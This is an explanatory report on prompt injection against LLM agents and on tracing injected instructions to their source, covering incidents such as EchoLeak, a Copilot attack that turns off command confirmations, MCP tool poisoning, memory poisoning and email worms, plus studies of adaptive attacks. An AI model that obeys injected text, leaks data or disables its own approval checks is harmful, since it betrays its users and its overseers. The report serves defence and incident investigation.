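# Prompt injection against LLM agents and the tracing of malicious instructions to their source

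## What an LLM agent is and what prompt injection does to it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates more text, one small piece at a time. An LLM agent is a system that lets an LLM use tools. The model chooses an action, such as reading a file, searching the web or sending a payment, and a surrounding program carries it out. This repeats until the task is done. Prompt injection is an attack on software built around LLMs. The attacker gets instructions into the text the model processes, and the model acts on them as if they came from someone authorized to instruct it.

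Agents are exposed to prompt injection because much of their work is reading text that other people wrote. An assistant that sorts email reads whatever strangers send, and one that compares prices reads whatever shops put on their pages. After a successful attack, someone has to work out what happened, and the first difficulty is the way an agent handles text.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The agent program first assembles a prompt from the developer's rules, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the working environment and, at the end, the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, meaning one action with its arguments. The program executes any requested call, appends the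 result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a message for the user. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Other agents follow much the same pattern. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, divides the loop into six steps. Two are optional: fetching background material from a database, and having the model write out its reasoning before it picks a tool.

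The context is all the text that the model receives at one step: the developer's standing rules (the system prompt), the user's request, the tool results so far and any memory the agent keeps. In Codex, each new prompt usually begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a web page that the agent read at its third step is still there at its thirtieth and could have influenced any call in between. The context grows this way until it nears the model's size limit, when the agent replaces it with a shorter summary. Whether or not the context has been summarized, the text that caused an action may have entered it long before the action.

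### One sequence of tokens

Before the model processes the context, software converts it into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's web page all end up in one list of numbers. The software developer Simon Willison used this in a 2023 post in his series *Prompt injection* (2025) to explain why putting quotation marks or other delimiters around untrusted text does little to help. The delimiters become numbers in the same list, and the model generates a statistically plausible continuation of the whole list.

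Special markers divide the list into roles. Bolin ranks these from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Agents add a role for tool output, which the model should use as information and never obey. Developers train their models to respect this ranking, but the training may not always work.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how several models assign roles to text. They built probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations which role it has assigned to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different role markers, so that only the markers differed. When they marked text written in a user's style as tool output, the probe for one model still gave it an 88% probability of being user text and only 9% of being tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make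 agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. This result is only a correlation, but in a related experiment they reworded attack texts to remove the imitated style while keeping the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Style seems to influence the role a model assigns much more than the role markers do.

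Newer models are much harder to attack than this might suggest. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs in July 2026. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Anthropic's coding agent, which ran with a classifier that approves or blocks actions. But in the same month Håkon Måløy published an attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word in which hidden instructions copy themselves from document to document. Microsoft had known about the attack for 144 days and still had no mitigation for the whole class. Ayush Paul also showed that month how a website could get Claude's chat assistant to leak a user's name, home city and employer, through a flaw that Anthropic has since fixed. So the best models have learned quite a strong tendency to keep instructions separate from data, but nothing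 in the model enforces that separation.

### The comparison with SQL injection

The attack got its name in September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which a prompt told GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French, while the passage itself contained a different order. GPT-3 carried out the order. It did so again when Goodside's prompt warned at length that the passage might contain tricks. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term the next day, by analogy with SQL injection. (The problem was known a little earlier: Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported it to OpenAI that May, as "command injection".)

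Programs use SQL to query databases. If a program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input, such as a user name, into a line of SQL, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead and get the database to run it, for example to delete a table. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with a placeholder for the user name and sending the name itself separately. The database then treats the input as a value, even if it looks like a command.

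Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison dangerous because it leads people with experience of web security to expect the same kind of fix. A database handles instructions and data differently, so a rule can keep them apart, but an LLM only predicts the next token. Training a model to prefer instructions, or highlighting which parts are data, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

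David C prefers to think of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges can trick into acting on their behalf. Developers can usually fix the classical version, but David C argues that with an LLM they can only limit what the deputy can do, and that they should not use an LLM for the job if the remaining risk is too high.

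The difference also affects how an attack is investigated. If a database ran an injected command, an investigator with the text of the query can parse it again and see exactly where the visitor's input became part of the command. An investigator can't find such a point in an LLM, because the malicious passage and the harmless ones went through the same computation, and so has to infer which of them produced the action.

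### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the application, as Goodside did. In indirect injection, the attacker puts them in material that someone else's agent reads as data, such as a web page, an email or a file. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection and demonstrated it against real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. The attacker needs no access to the victim's system, only a way to write something that the system is likely to retrieve.

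Greshake and colleagues also noticed that an attacker might not have to script the attack in detail. Their qualitative evidence suggests that stating a goal could be enough, since the model would come up with its own steps. This makes the logs harder to interpret later, because the recorded tool calls need not resemble anything in the injected text.

Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, though people often confuse the two. In jailbreaking, the user tries to get a model past the safety limits that its developer trained into it, for instance to obtain a recipe for napalm. In a March 2024 post, Willison wrote that an attack is prompt injection only if someone has concatenated trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. By this test, direct injection is close to jailbreaking because the user is the attacker in both, but direct injection targets the application developer's instructions,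 while jailbreaking targets the model's own limits. The two can overlap, because many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, and anyone who overrides that prompt by injection also gets past those rules.

Official usage is looser. NIST, the US standards agency, put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection in its January 2024 taxonomy. Willison called this a misclassification in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two widely used catalogues of AI security risks, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications and MITRE ATLAS, also class jailbreaking as prompt injection. Incident counts that rely on these categories may therefore mix two rather different kinds of attack.

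Tracing an indirect injection is very different from tracing a jailbreak. A jailbreak's hostile text is in the user's own messages, which are normally linked to an account. With an indirect injection, the user made an innocent request and is probably the victim, and whoever wrote the hostile text may never have accessed the system.

### A bill in a file

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test environment for agents that includes a simulated bank. A simple example combines one of its tasks, paying a bill from a named text file, with one of the attacker's goals, sending money to the attacker's own account.

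Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill in a file. The context initially holds the system prompt and this request. The model generates a tool call to read the file, which adds the file's contents to the context: the company's name, the amount, the account number, and, below them, an instruction somebody has added for the agent to send the payment to another account. The model then generates a payment call with the right amount but the wrong account number. The payment tool reports success, and the agent tells the user that it has paid the bill.

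Each call looks normal. The agent read the file once and made one payment, as the task required. Only the account number is wrong, and checking it against the user's request wouldn't reveal the error, because the user never gave an account number and the agent was supposed to get it from the file.

Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, meaning that the user has authorised the agent to let what it reads determine what it does. They argue that most defences and benchmarks overlook these tasks. An agent that ignored everything in the file would be safe from the added passage, but it could not pay the bill. They tested eight defences on context-dependent tasks, and none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. They also found that many defences that do well on older benchmarks do so by suppressing the material the agent reads.

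The fraudster could also steal the money by replacing the account number on the bill, without adding any instruction. This is ordinary invoice fraud, and it would work on a human clerk too. The payment looks the same in both cases, so the payment record alone is not enough to show that an injection took place.

### What an investigator has to find out

Some weeks later the electricity company sends a reminder, and the user finds that the money went to a stranger. Investigators start from the payment and work backward to answer three questions.

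The bill file is the most obvious source of the text that caused the payment, but the context also held the system prompt, the request, and perhaps an old memory entry or another document from the same session. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) uses the term "agent action attribution" for the problem of identifying which past interactions contributed to an agent's action. For the bill, an investigator would want to identify the particular passage, to tell whether it was an injected instruction or a doctored account number.

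*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supplies three useful terms for describing how an injected instruction reached the agent and what it did. The injection source is the document that carries the malicious instruction, here the bill file. The injection point is the place in the log where the instruction entered the context, here the tool call that read the file. The attack chain is the ordered series of tool calls that the instruction caused. For the bill, that is a single payment. In the paper's own example, it is four calls scattered among legitimate ones. The first registered the attacker's access key and the last wiped the agent's working memory, so an auditor who noticed only the last would miss the key. The injection point is also only the last step in the text's route to the agent. The file may have come as an email attachment or through a shared folder, and the agent's log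 may not record which.

Yao and colleagues trace an attack back only as far as the web page or email that contained the malicious instruction. To find out who put it there, an investigator needs other records, such as the file's edit history or the account that uploaded it, and these can mislead. For example, someone who sent a bill containing the instruction may have passed it on without reading it, or may have lost control of their account. An investigator can therefore be nearly certain which passage carried the attack and still have no idea who planted it.

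## How malicious instructions enter an agent, persist and become actions

The electricity bill was a file someone had sent to the user. Agents also read web pages, code, tool descriptions, their own notes and messages from other agents, and a different group of people can write to each of these channels. An investigator who knows which channel an instruction came through therefore knows roughly who could have planted it, and which records outside the agent's own log might help.

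### Web pages and the browser

Anyone can publish a web page, and an agent that searches the web will read pages by people its user has never heard of. The text of each page enters the context as a tool result.

In October 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a single web page can affect ChatGPT's later conversations. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, 2026) describes the attack step by step. ChatGPT read the page for a user, and instructions on the page caused it to save an entry in its long-term memory, a set of notes that go into the context of every later conversation. That entry caused ChatGPT to fetch new instructions from a second page, which Rehberger could edit at any time, and to leak the user's data. Someone who inspected the memory afterwards would find the entry but not the instructions on the second page, and a real attacker could delete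 those after use.

An assistant built into a browser has a further weakness, because it shares the browser with other software. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes July 2026 research by the firm Manifold Security, which found that any other installed extension could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The assistant waits for a click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that a person had clicked, so another extension could fake the click. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high, and as critical for users who had allowed the assistant to act without asking, because it then reads the material silently.

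This attack uses a built-in task, and only the user's consent is false. It needs no hostile text, so an investigator who searched the context for an injected instruction would find none.

### Email and documents

An outsider can usually get text to someone's agent with only an email address. Using a document takes slightly more, such as access to a shared folder or an upload form.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. For each question, it searches these stores and adds the most relevant passages to the context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Outsiders cannot question Copilot, but it searches mailboxes that contain their emails. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how researchers at the security group Aim Labs used this to extract data from a company.

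The attacker's email contained instructions worded as if for the employee who received it, and Microsoft's injection classifier missed them. The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question and the search placed the email in the context beside the company's own documents. The model then put sensitive data from the context into the address of an image in its answer, and the employee's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email. Anything in the context could leak, including earlier chat messages and retrieved files.

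According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June. It is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

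An investigator at the company would have had trouble seeing the leak. The image request went first to a Microsoft service, which passed it on to the attacker's server, so the company's network records would show only a connection to Microsoft. ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent, might leave even less evidence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that a crafted email led the agent to collect data from the user's Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The agent made the request from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. In cases like these, the vendor has the best evidence. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in August 2025, again with no known victims.

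### Code repositories

Programming agents read source code, comments and bug reports. On a public project, strangers can usually file a bug report, and a developer who downloads someone else's code gets whatever its contributors wrote.

Rehberger described an attack of this kind on Copilot in *GitHub Copilot*, an August 2025 post on the blog Embrace The Red. In the editor VS Code, Copilot normally needed the developer's approval to run a command. But it could edit files in the project folder without approval, including one with a setting that turned off all confirmations. Text hidden in the project caused Copilot to change that setting, and from then on it could run any command on the developer's computer. The first demonstration opened the calculator, and another downloaded malware and connected the machine to a remote control server.

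Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in its August updates. At least two other researchers had found it independently. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, classifies the attack as requiring some action by the user. In August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted in that record that there was no known exploitation. The fix may have been incomplete. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, a page that collects posts about the flaw, includes a November 2025 post by someone who reported bypassing the fix, after which Microsoft released another.

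The attack chain here begins with a small edit to a settings file, a kind of edit programming agents make all the time. Copilot works under the developer's account, so the operating system would attribute both the edit and the commands to the developer. The changed setting outlasts the session, so confirmations stay off and the harmful command could come in a later session than the hostile text.

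### Tool descriptions

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools and describes each one in ordinary language. The agent program adds these descriptions to the model's context so that the model can call the tools. Whoever runs the server writes the descriptions, and the user may never read them.

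The security company Invariant Labs named this problem "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on 1 April. It listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and the code editor Cursor among the providers whose products were susceptible. Six days later, it demonstrated an attack in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). An agent had access to a trustworthy WhatsApp server and a second server controlled by the attacker. The second server extracted the user's message history through the first. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent this because the agent could read the messages just as the user could. Invariant Labs also released a scanner for MCP servers.

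*WhatsApp MCP exploited* (pratikdhanave, 2025) describes a second route that required no malicious server. The instruction came in an ordinary WhatsApp message, so the attacker only had to be able to message the victim.

The first version is awkward to investigate because the harmful call went to the WhatsApp tool, which was working properly, and the malicious server need not have received any call. *Jumping the line* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that tool descriptions in general can influence the model before anyone uses the tool. The firm's *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a version that stays inactive until the user happens to type a common phrase, at which point the agent forwards the whole conversation. The injection point is then the moment when the tool list entered the context, perhaps hours before anything went wrong,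 and an investigator who examines only tool results will miss it.

### Memory and configuration files

Many agents keep notes for later sessions, about a user's preferences or a project's design, and have configuration files with settings and standing instructions. The user, the agent and any program running under the user's account can write to both. When a team shares its configuration, more people can change it. Check Point Research noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stores a project's settings in a file in the repository. Anyone who can commit changes to the project can alter that file, and teammates receive it when they download the project.

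Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco found a way to take over Claude Code's memory. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a Cisco researcher's article for the security foundation OWASP, calls the attack MemoryTrap. A developer asks Claude Code to set up a downloaded project and agrees when it offers to install the packages the project needs. One package runs a script during installation, which is a normal feature of the package system. The script overwrites a global settings file and the memory files of every project on the computer. The settings add text to the context before every prompt. The script also turns memory loading back on if the developer has switched it off.

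Claude Code placed the first 200 lines of a memory file in the system prompt, so the model treated them as rules from its operator or user. Habler and Chang first tested this with a harmless rule to begin every answer with a certain phrase, and Claude Code followed it each time. They then filled the memory with bad security advice. When they asked where to store a secret access key, the agent recommended putting it in the shared source code, gave no warning, and offered to set up the files. The effect lasted across projects and restarts.

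In version 2.1.50, Anthropic stopped placing user memories in the system prompt. It also told Cisco that it regards the user of the machine as fully trusted, including any scripts that run as the user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This is fair as to how the attack starts, since the developer ran a malicious program and no hostile text had to persuade the model. Such a program can also steal files without an agent's help. But altered memory is harder to notice than malware. The agent can keep giving bad advice long after the package is gone, and a developer who follows that advice will introduce the weakness themselves. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Habler said that one poisoned memory entry can spread across sessions, users and subagents.

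### Saved in one session, obeyed in another

MemoryTrap used a script to write to memory, but an attacker can also get the agent to write to it, as Rehberger did with ChatGPT. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this case and calls it cross-session stored prompt injection. The paper compares it to stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves malicious code on a website that later delivers it to other visitors.

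Their definition requires that something derived from the hostile text remains in storage after the session ends, that a later session loads it into the context, and that it changes the agent's behaviour in the way the attacker wanted. The attacker has no direct access to the storage and cannot force the agent to load anything. The attacker also does not need to know what the user will ask, or to still be present when the attack takes effect.

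Xie and colleagues built 486 test cases in online shopping, travel and finance around a simulated agent with a memory, a file workspace and 14 tools. In the first session, the agent received a hostile request and could save information. The researchers then deleted the conversation and kept only the stored state. In the second session, the agent received an innocent request. They ran every case three times and tested five models.

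They measured each step separately. If an attack is tried *N* times, and the agent saves the material in *W* of them, loads it later in *I* of those and acts on it in *A* of those, then

overall success = (*W*/*N*) × (*I*/*W*) × (*A*/*I*) = *A*/*N*.

On average the agents saved the material 77.4% of the time, loaded it in 86.3% of the remaining cases and acted on it in 64.6% of those. Overall, 41.9% of attempts succeeded. (Multiplying the three averages gives a slightly higher number, because the rates vary between models.)

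The models failed at different steps. In the shopping tests, GLM-5.1 saved the material only 37.0% of the time but acted on it every time it later loaded it. Llama-3.1-8B saved it 96.3% of the time but acted on it in only 39.6% of the cases where it loaded it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small, old model, had the lowest overall rate in all three settings, apparently because it often did nothing with the text it had loaded. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest in all three, with a peak of 73.6% in finance. More capable models are therefore not necessarily safer against this attack, although the study did not include the strongest models available today.

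Agents always loaded material from stores that are included in the context of every session, but they loaded material from searchable stores only about half the time, mostly because they never ran the search. Nassi and colleagues draw the same distinction between "retrieval-independent" and "retrieval-dependent" persistence, and note that an instruction in a searchable store may only come up when the user asks about something related. The same poisoned store can therefore produce a bad action one day and none the next, so failing to reproduce an incident does not prove that the store is clean.

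The attacker's aim mattered even more. Attacks that planted a false fact succeeded 73.6% of the time, attacks on the agent's actions 35.5%, and attempts to change how the agent weighed options 6.8%. This makes cases like the electricity bill worrying, because a wrong account number is a false fact and contains no order that a reader or a filter could recognise.

Xie and colleagues tried four open-source injection detectors on both sessions, and all four missed most of the attacks. The best flagged 14.8% in the first session and 36.2% in the second, and the worst flagged none in the first and 0.4% in the second. Someone who scans an agent's memory with tools like these after an incident should expect to miss most of the malicious instructions in it.

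These figures are for agents that received the hostile material as a request. Agents may be less willing to save material they find on a web page. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) examines this harder attack, in which the attacker only publishes material and never contacts the agent, and finds that memory poisoning is still possible.

*Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models over several sessions and found that models that refused to carry out a malicious instruction sometimes left it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model could pick it up. Some agents responded to an attack by deleting the text or adding security rules to their own memory, but others moved the risky instructions to a more trusted location. Investigators therefore cannot rule out a session as the origin of a later incident just because the log shows that the agent refused.

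### Messages from other agents

Agents also receive text from one another. A main agent may hand part of a task to a subagent, which has its own context and returns a report. Two people's assistants may exchange emails or work on the same documents. Anyone who can get text in front of one of these agents can write in the channels between them, even though only agents are supposed to write there.

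The best-known demonstration is Morris II, an email worm from March 2024. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) explain how it spread in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, published in Lawfare. An email with hidden instructions stayed in the victim's mailbox. When the victim asked an email assistant to draft a message, the assistant retrieved that email as background and followed its instructions by copying them into the draft, along with private data. Once the victim sent the draft, the recipients' assistants could do the same. Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word spreads in much the same way.

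Each victim of such a worm gets the instruction from the previous victim, probably a colleague or a customer. The log of any one assistant leads back only to that person's email. To find the first email, an investigator would have to examine the mailboxes one after another, and some of them may belong to other companies.

Text can also pass between products that share a database, without anyone sending a message. In AgentFlayer, an August 2025 demonstration that Nassi and colleagues include in their survey, a ticket in the task tracker Jira led the programming assistant Cursor to leak credentials.

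### How a text loses its origin

When an agent first reads a web page or a file, the program marks the text as tool output, and the log usually contains the call that fetched it. Three ordinary operations can remove that mark.

When a model summarises a long context, it may put a sentence from a stranger's page next to the user's own wishes, in the same style and without references. Unless the program adds labels, nothing in the summary distinguishes the two. Xie and colleagues' definition allows the stored version to be a summary or a paraphrase, as long as the influence survives. Searching the storage for the attacker's exact words may then find nothing.

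Saving text to memory can also give it more authority. Before Anthropic's fix, notes in Claude Code's memory went straight into the system prompt. The least trusted text in one session could therefore become part of the most trusted text in the next, and the model would have no way to identify it as a stranger's.

When the main agent delegates work, it writes the subagent's task. If a hostile instruction has influenced the main agent, it may reach the subagent as part of what looks like a proper assignment. The subagent's log would contain the assignment and tool calls that match it, so the subagent would appear to have acted correctly to someone reading only that log. A subagent's report can also carry hostile instructions back to the main agent.

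Suppose the agent in the earlier example saves a note of the electricity company's account number, as given in the doctored file, instead of paying the bill at once. A month later the user asks it to pay the next bill, and a subagent makes the payment using the number in the note. This second bill is genuine, and the log for that day contains no hostile text, only a number in the agent's own notes. The user may have deleted the original file by then. Ye and colleagues found that models seem to judge who is speaking largely by style, so a note in the agent's own words may be more convincing to it than the original file was.

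For these reasons, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, want incident reports to cover what an agent read from and wrote to its memory, and what each agent delegated and to which other agent.

### The promptware kill chain

Security analysts often divide an intrusion into stages, called a "kill chain", because blocking any necessary stage stops the attack. Nassi and colleagues apply this to LLM systems. They use "promptware" to mean input that exploits an LLM to misuse the permissions of the application around it. Their January 2026 paper proposed five stages, and a revised version has seven. They also list 36 documented attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, with the stages each reached.

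| Stage | What happens | Attacks that reached it, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The attacker gets the model past its safety training or the application's restrictions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The hijacked model finds out which data and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instruction survives in memory or in material that the agent will retrieve again | 17 |
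| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The agent leaks data, sends money or runs commands for the attacker | 36 |

An attack can skip stages, such as reconnaissance when the attacker already knows the product, but command and control is possible only after persistence. Of the 36 attacks, nine reached five stages, 13 reached four, 11 reached three and three reached two. EchoLeak and the GitHub Copilot attack reached four. Morris II reached five, as did Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT's memory, which was the first with command and control. No attack from 2023 got beyond three stages, while 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 reached at least four.

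Nassi and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacks are maturing. They are probably right, but most of the 36 attacks are demonstrations by researchers, who choose what to demonstrate. The products they tested had also gained memory and more tools over the same period, and an attack on a chatbot with no memory cannot reach the persistence stage.

They also apply the labels rather loosely. They count EchoLeak as persistent because the email stays in the mailbox, although Copilot never saved an instruction. An investigator can still read that email and see its sender and date, whereas a poisoned memory may leave only a note of unknown origin.

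The number of stages an attack reaches is also a poor guide to the damage it does. An attack on Devin, a programming agent, reached only three stages but ended with the attacker's malware running on the machine. The attacker then no longer needs the agent, because the malware provides conventional persistence and remote control. An investigator has to switch from the agent's log to ordinary computer forensics.

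Some of the losses have been real. In November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer $47,000. But Pustozerova and colleagues cite research showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods such as phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software packages. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, before most of the attacks in the table, so the preference may have weakened. Even so, an investigator who finds a strange payment in an agent's log should check for a stolen password as well as an injected instruction.

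## How repeated probing finds a working attack

An attacker who can get text into an agent's context still has to find wording that the model will follow. Current models ignore most injected instructions, so the first attempt will probably fail. But trying again takes little effort, and the attacker can use the result of each attempt to improve the next.

### Trying, observing and revising

In iterative probing, the attacker puts text where the agent will read it, observes what the agent does, and revises the text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most adaptive attacks as following this kind of loop, whether a person or a program revises the text.

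Test results depend heavily on how much of this loop the testers allow. A fixed attack uses one text from an existing collection, whatever the target. In a repeated attack, the attacker tries several such texts but doesn't learn from the results. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses each result to decide what to try next.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that machine learning researchers use "adaptive" for an attacker who knows which defence the target has, while security researchers use it for one who keeps interacting with the target. An attacker who knows the defence well might succeed at the first attempt. Only repeated interaction with the victim's own agent leaves a series of attempts in the victim's records.

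An attacker who hides an instruction in a web page or a bill usually doesn't see the agent's answer. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that such an attacker learns only of successes. For example, a fraudster who redirects payments can count the payments that arrive but not the attempts that failed.

Ma and colleagues had an LLM revise injections using only this information, then tested them on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. The injection detector PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack, but the revised attacks succeeded against it 28.0% of the time. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, and only one of these, Progent, remained effective against the revised ones. The attacks also succeeded much more often when the user let the content the agent read determine what it did. The electricity bill request is slightly safer because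 the user asked for a payment and left only the details to the file.

### Why the rate for one attempt misleads

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

By this formula, even an attack that works only 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries.

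Real results don't follow the formula exactly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives benchmark figures from the security firm Gray Swan for this model, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Given the 4.7% rate for one attempt, the formula would have predicted 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred.

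The formula overestimates because it gives every scenario the same chance of breaking. If half of all attempts succeed in one scenario and none succeed in another, the average rate is 25%, and the formula predicts a 94% chance of success within ten attempts. But the attacker almost always breaks the first scenario within ten attempts and never breaks the second, so the true figure across both is about 50%. Any difference in success rates between scenarios makes the formula overestimate in this way.

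A simple model of this kind fits the Opus 4.5 figures well. If 37% of scenarios never broke and each attempt in the others had a 7.5% chance of success, the attacker would succeed in 4.7% of scenarios with one attempt, 34% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The true pattern is surely less tidy, and other distributions would fit these three numbers equally well. But a large group of scenarios that hardly ever break seems the most likely explanation.

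Newer results show directly how unevenly attacks succeed across scenarios. The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's July 2026 report on the model's abilities and safety tests, includes 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. An attack program made 200 attempts in each. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about nine scenarios would have been broken at least once.

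A published success rate is therefore clear only if readers know whether it counts attempts or scenarios. Anthropic had earlier tested Opus 4.5 in a browser, allowing an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, and reported that 1.4% of attempts succeeded with its improved safeguards. Those successes could all have come from one environment, or the attacker could have succeeded once or twice in every environment. The recent system cards give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

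An average rate is also a poor guide to any particular incident. If the user's agent was doing one of the weak tasks, an injection may have been quite likely to work, even on a model with an excellent average. An investigator who can rebuild the agent's setup would learn more by running that task many times.

The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts is more likely to succeed on the hundredth than on the first, so a success rate measured on early attempts will be too low for later ones.

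### Twelve defences and a 500-round campaign

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested adaptive attacks in October 2025 on 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. They used three kinds of automated search and an online competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

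Two of the defences try to make the user's task clearer to the model. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, the test environment with the simulated bank, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. An automated search raised the success rate to over 95% for both. The human participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

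This is strong evidence that tests with fixed attacks can be nearly worthless as a measure of safety, but weaker evidence of how much effort an attack on a real product would take. The researchers assumed plenty of computing power and did not measure how much each defence slowed them down. They also tested each defence alone, whereas companies usually combine several.

Training can also work better than the 2025 results might suggest. He et al. trained models on a wide variety of attacks, then tested them on AgentDojo against programs that adapted their attacks. The attacks succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time against the three models they tested this way.

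*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) followed attacks for much longer. The researchers put three secrets in the system prompt of a chatbot running Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Google's safety filters off. A second program, running the same model, sent the chatbot ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and used the replies to write later messages. This was direct injection, and the chatbot had no tools, so the results don't apply to agents that read hostile documents.

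After 25 rounds, most of the defences looked quite good, and only the chatbot with no defence had revealed everything. In longer campaigns, a filter on incoming messages failed at round 39, security rules in the system prompt at round 49, and delimiters around the user's text at round 84. Ranking the system prompt above the user's messages held until round 247, and placing security rules at both ends of the prompt held until round 277, by which time the attacker had sent more than 2,700 messages.

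The attacker usually got nothing, or a stray phrase from the instructions, until one reply suddenly contained nearly all of them. Deep and colleagues describe this as a long probing phase followed by a breakthrough. But the same pattern would appear if the attacker learned nothing and had a small, constant chance of success. Such waiting times vary widely by chance, so the difference between rounds 247 and 277 probably means little.

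One defence, ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt, never leaked. An attacker's wording cannot change the rule such code applies. Deep and colleagues ran it three times by itself and three times alongside all the other defences, for 15,000 attacks in total. However, they also measured leaks by searching for text from the system prompt, so the filter blocked much the same thing they counted as a leak. They acknowledge that a reply giving a secret in paraphrased or encoded form could escape both the filter and the leak measurement.

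The researchers conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but in their own tests one combination apparently revealed no secret in 500 rounds. It included all the defences except the output filter. Of 5,000 attacks against it, 23 leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.10, and a single secret would have scored 0.30. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tests of such defences.

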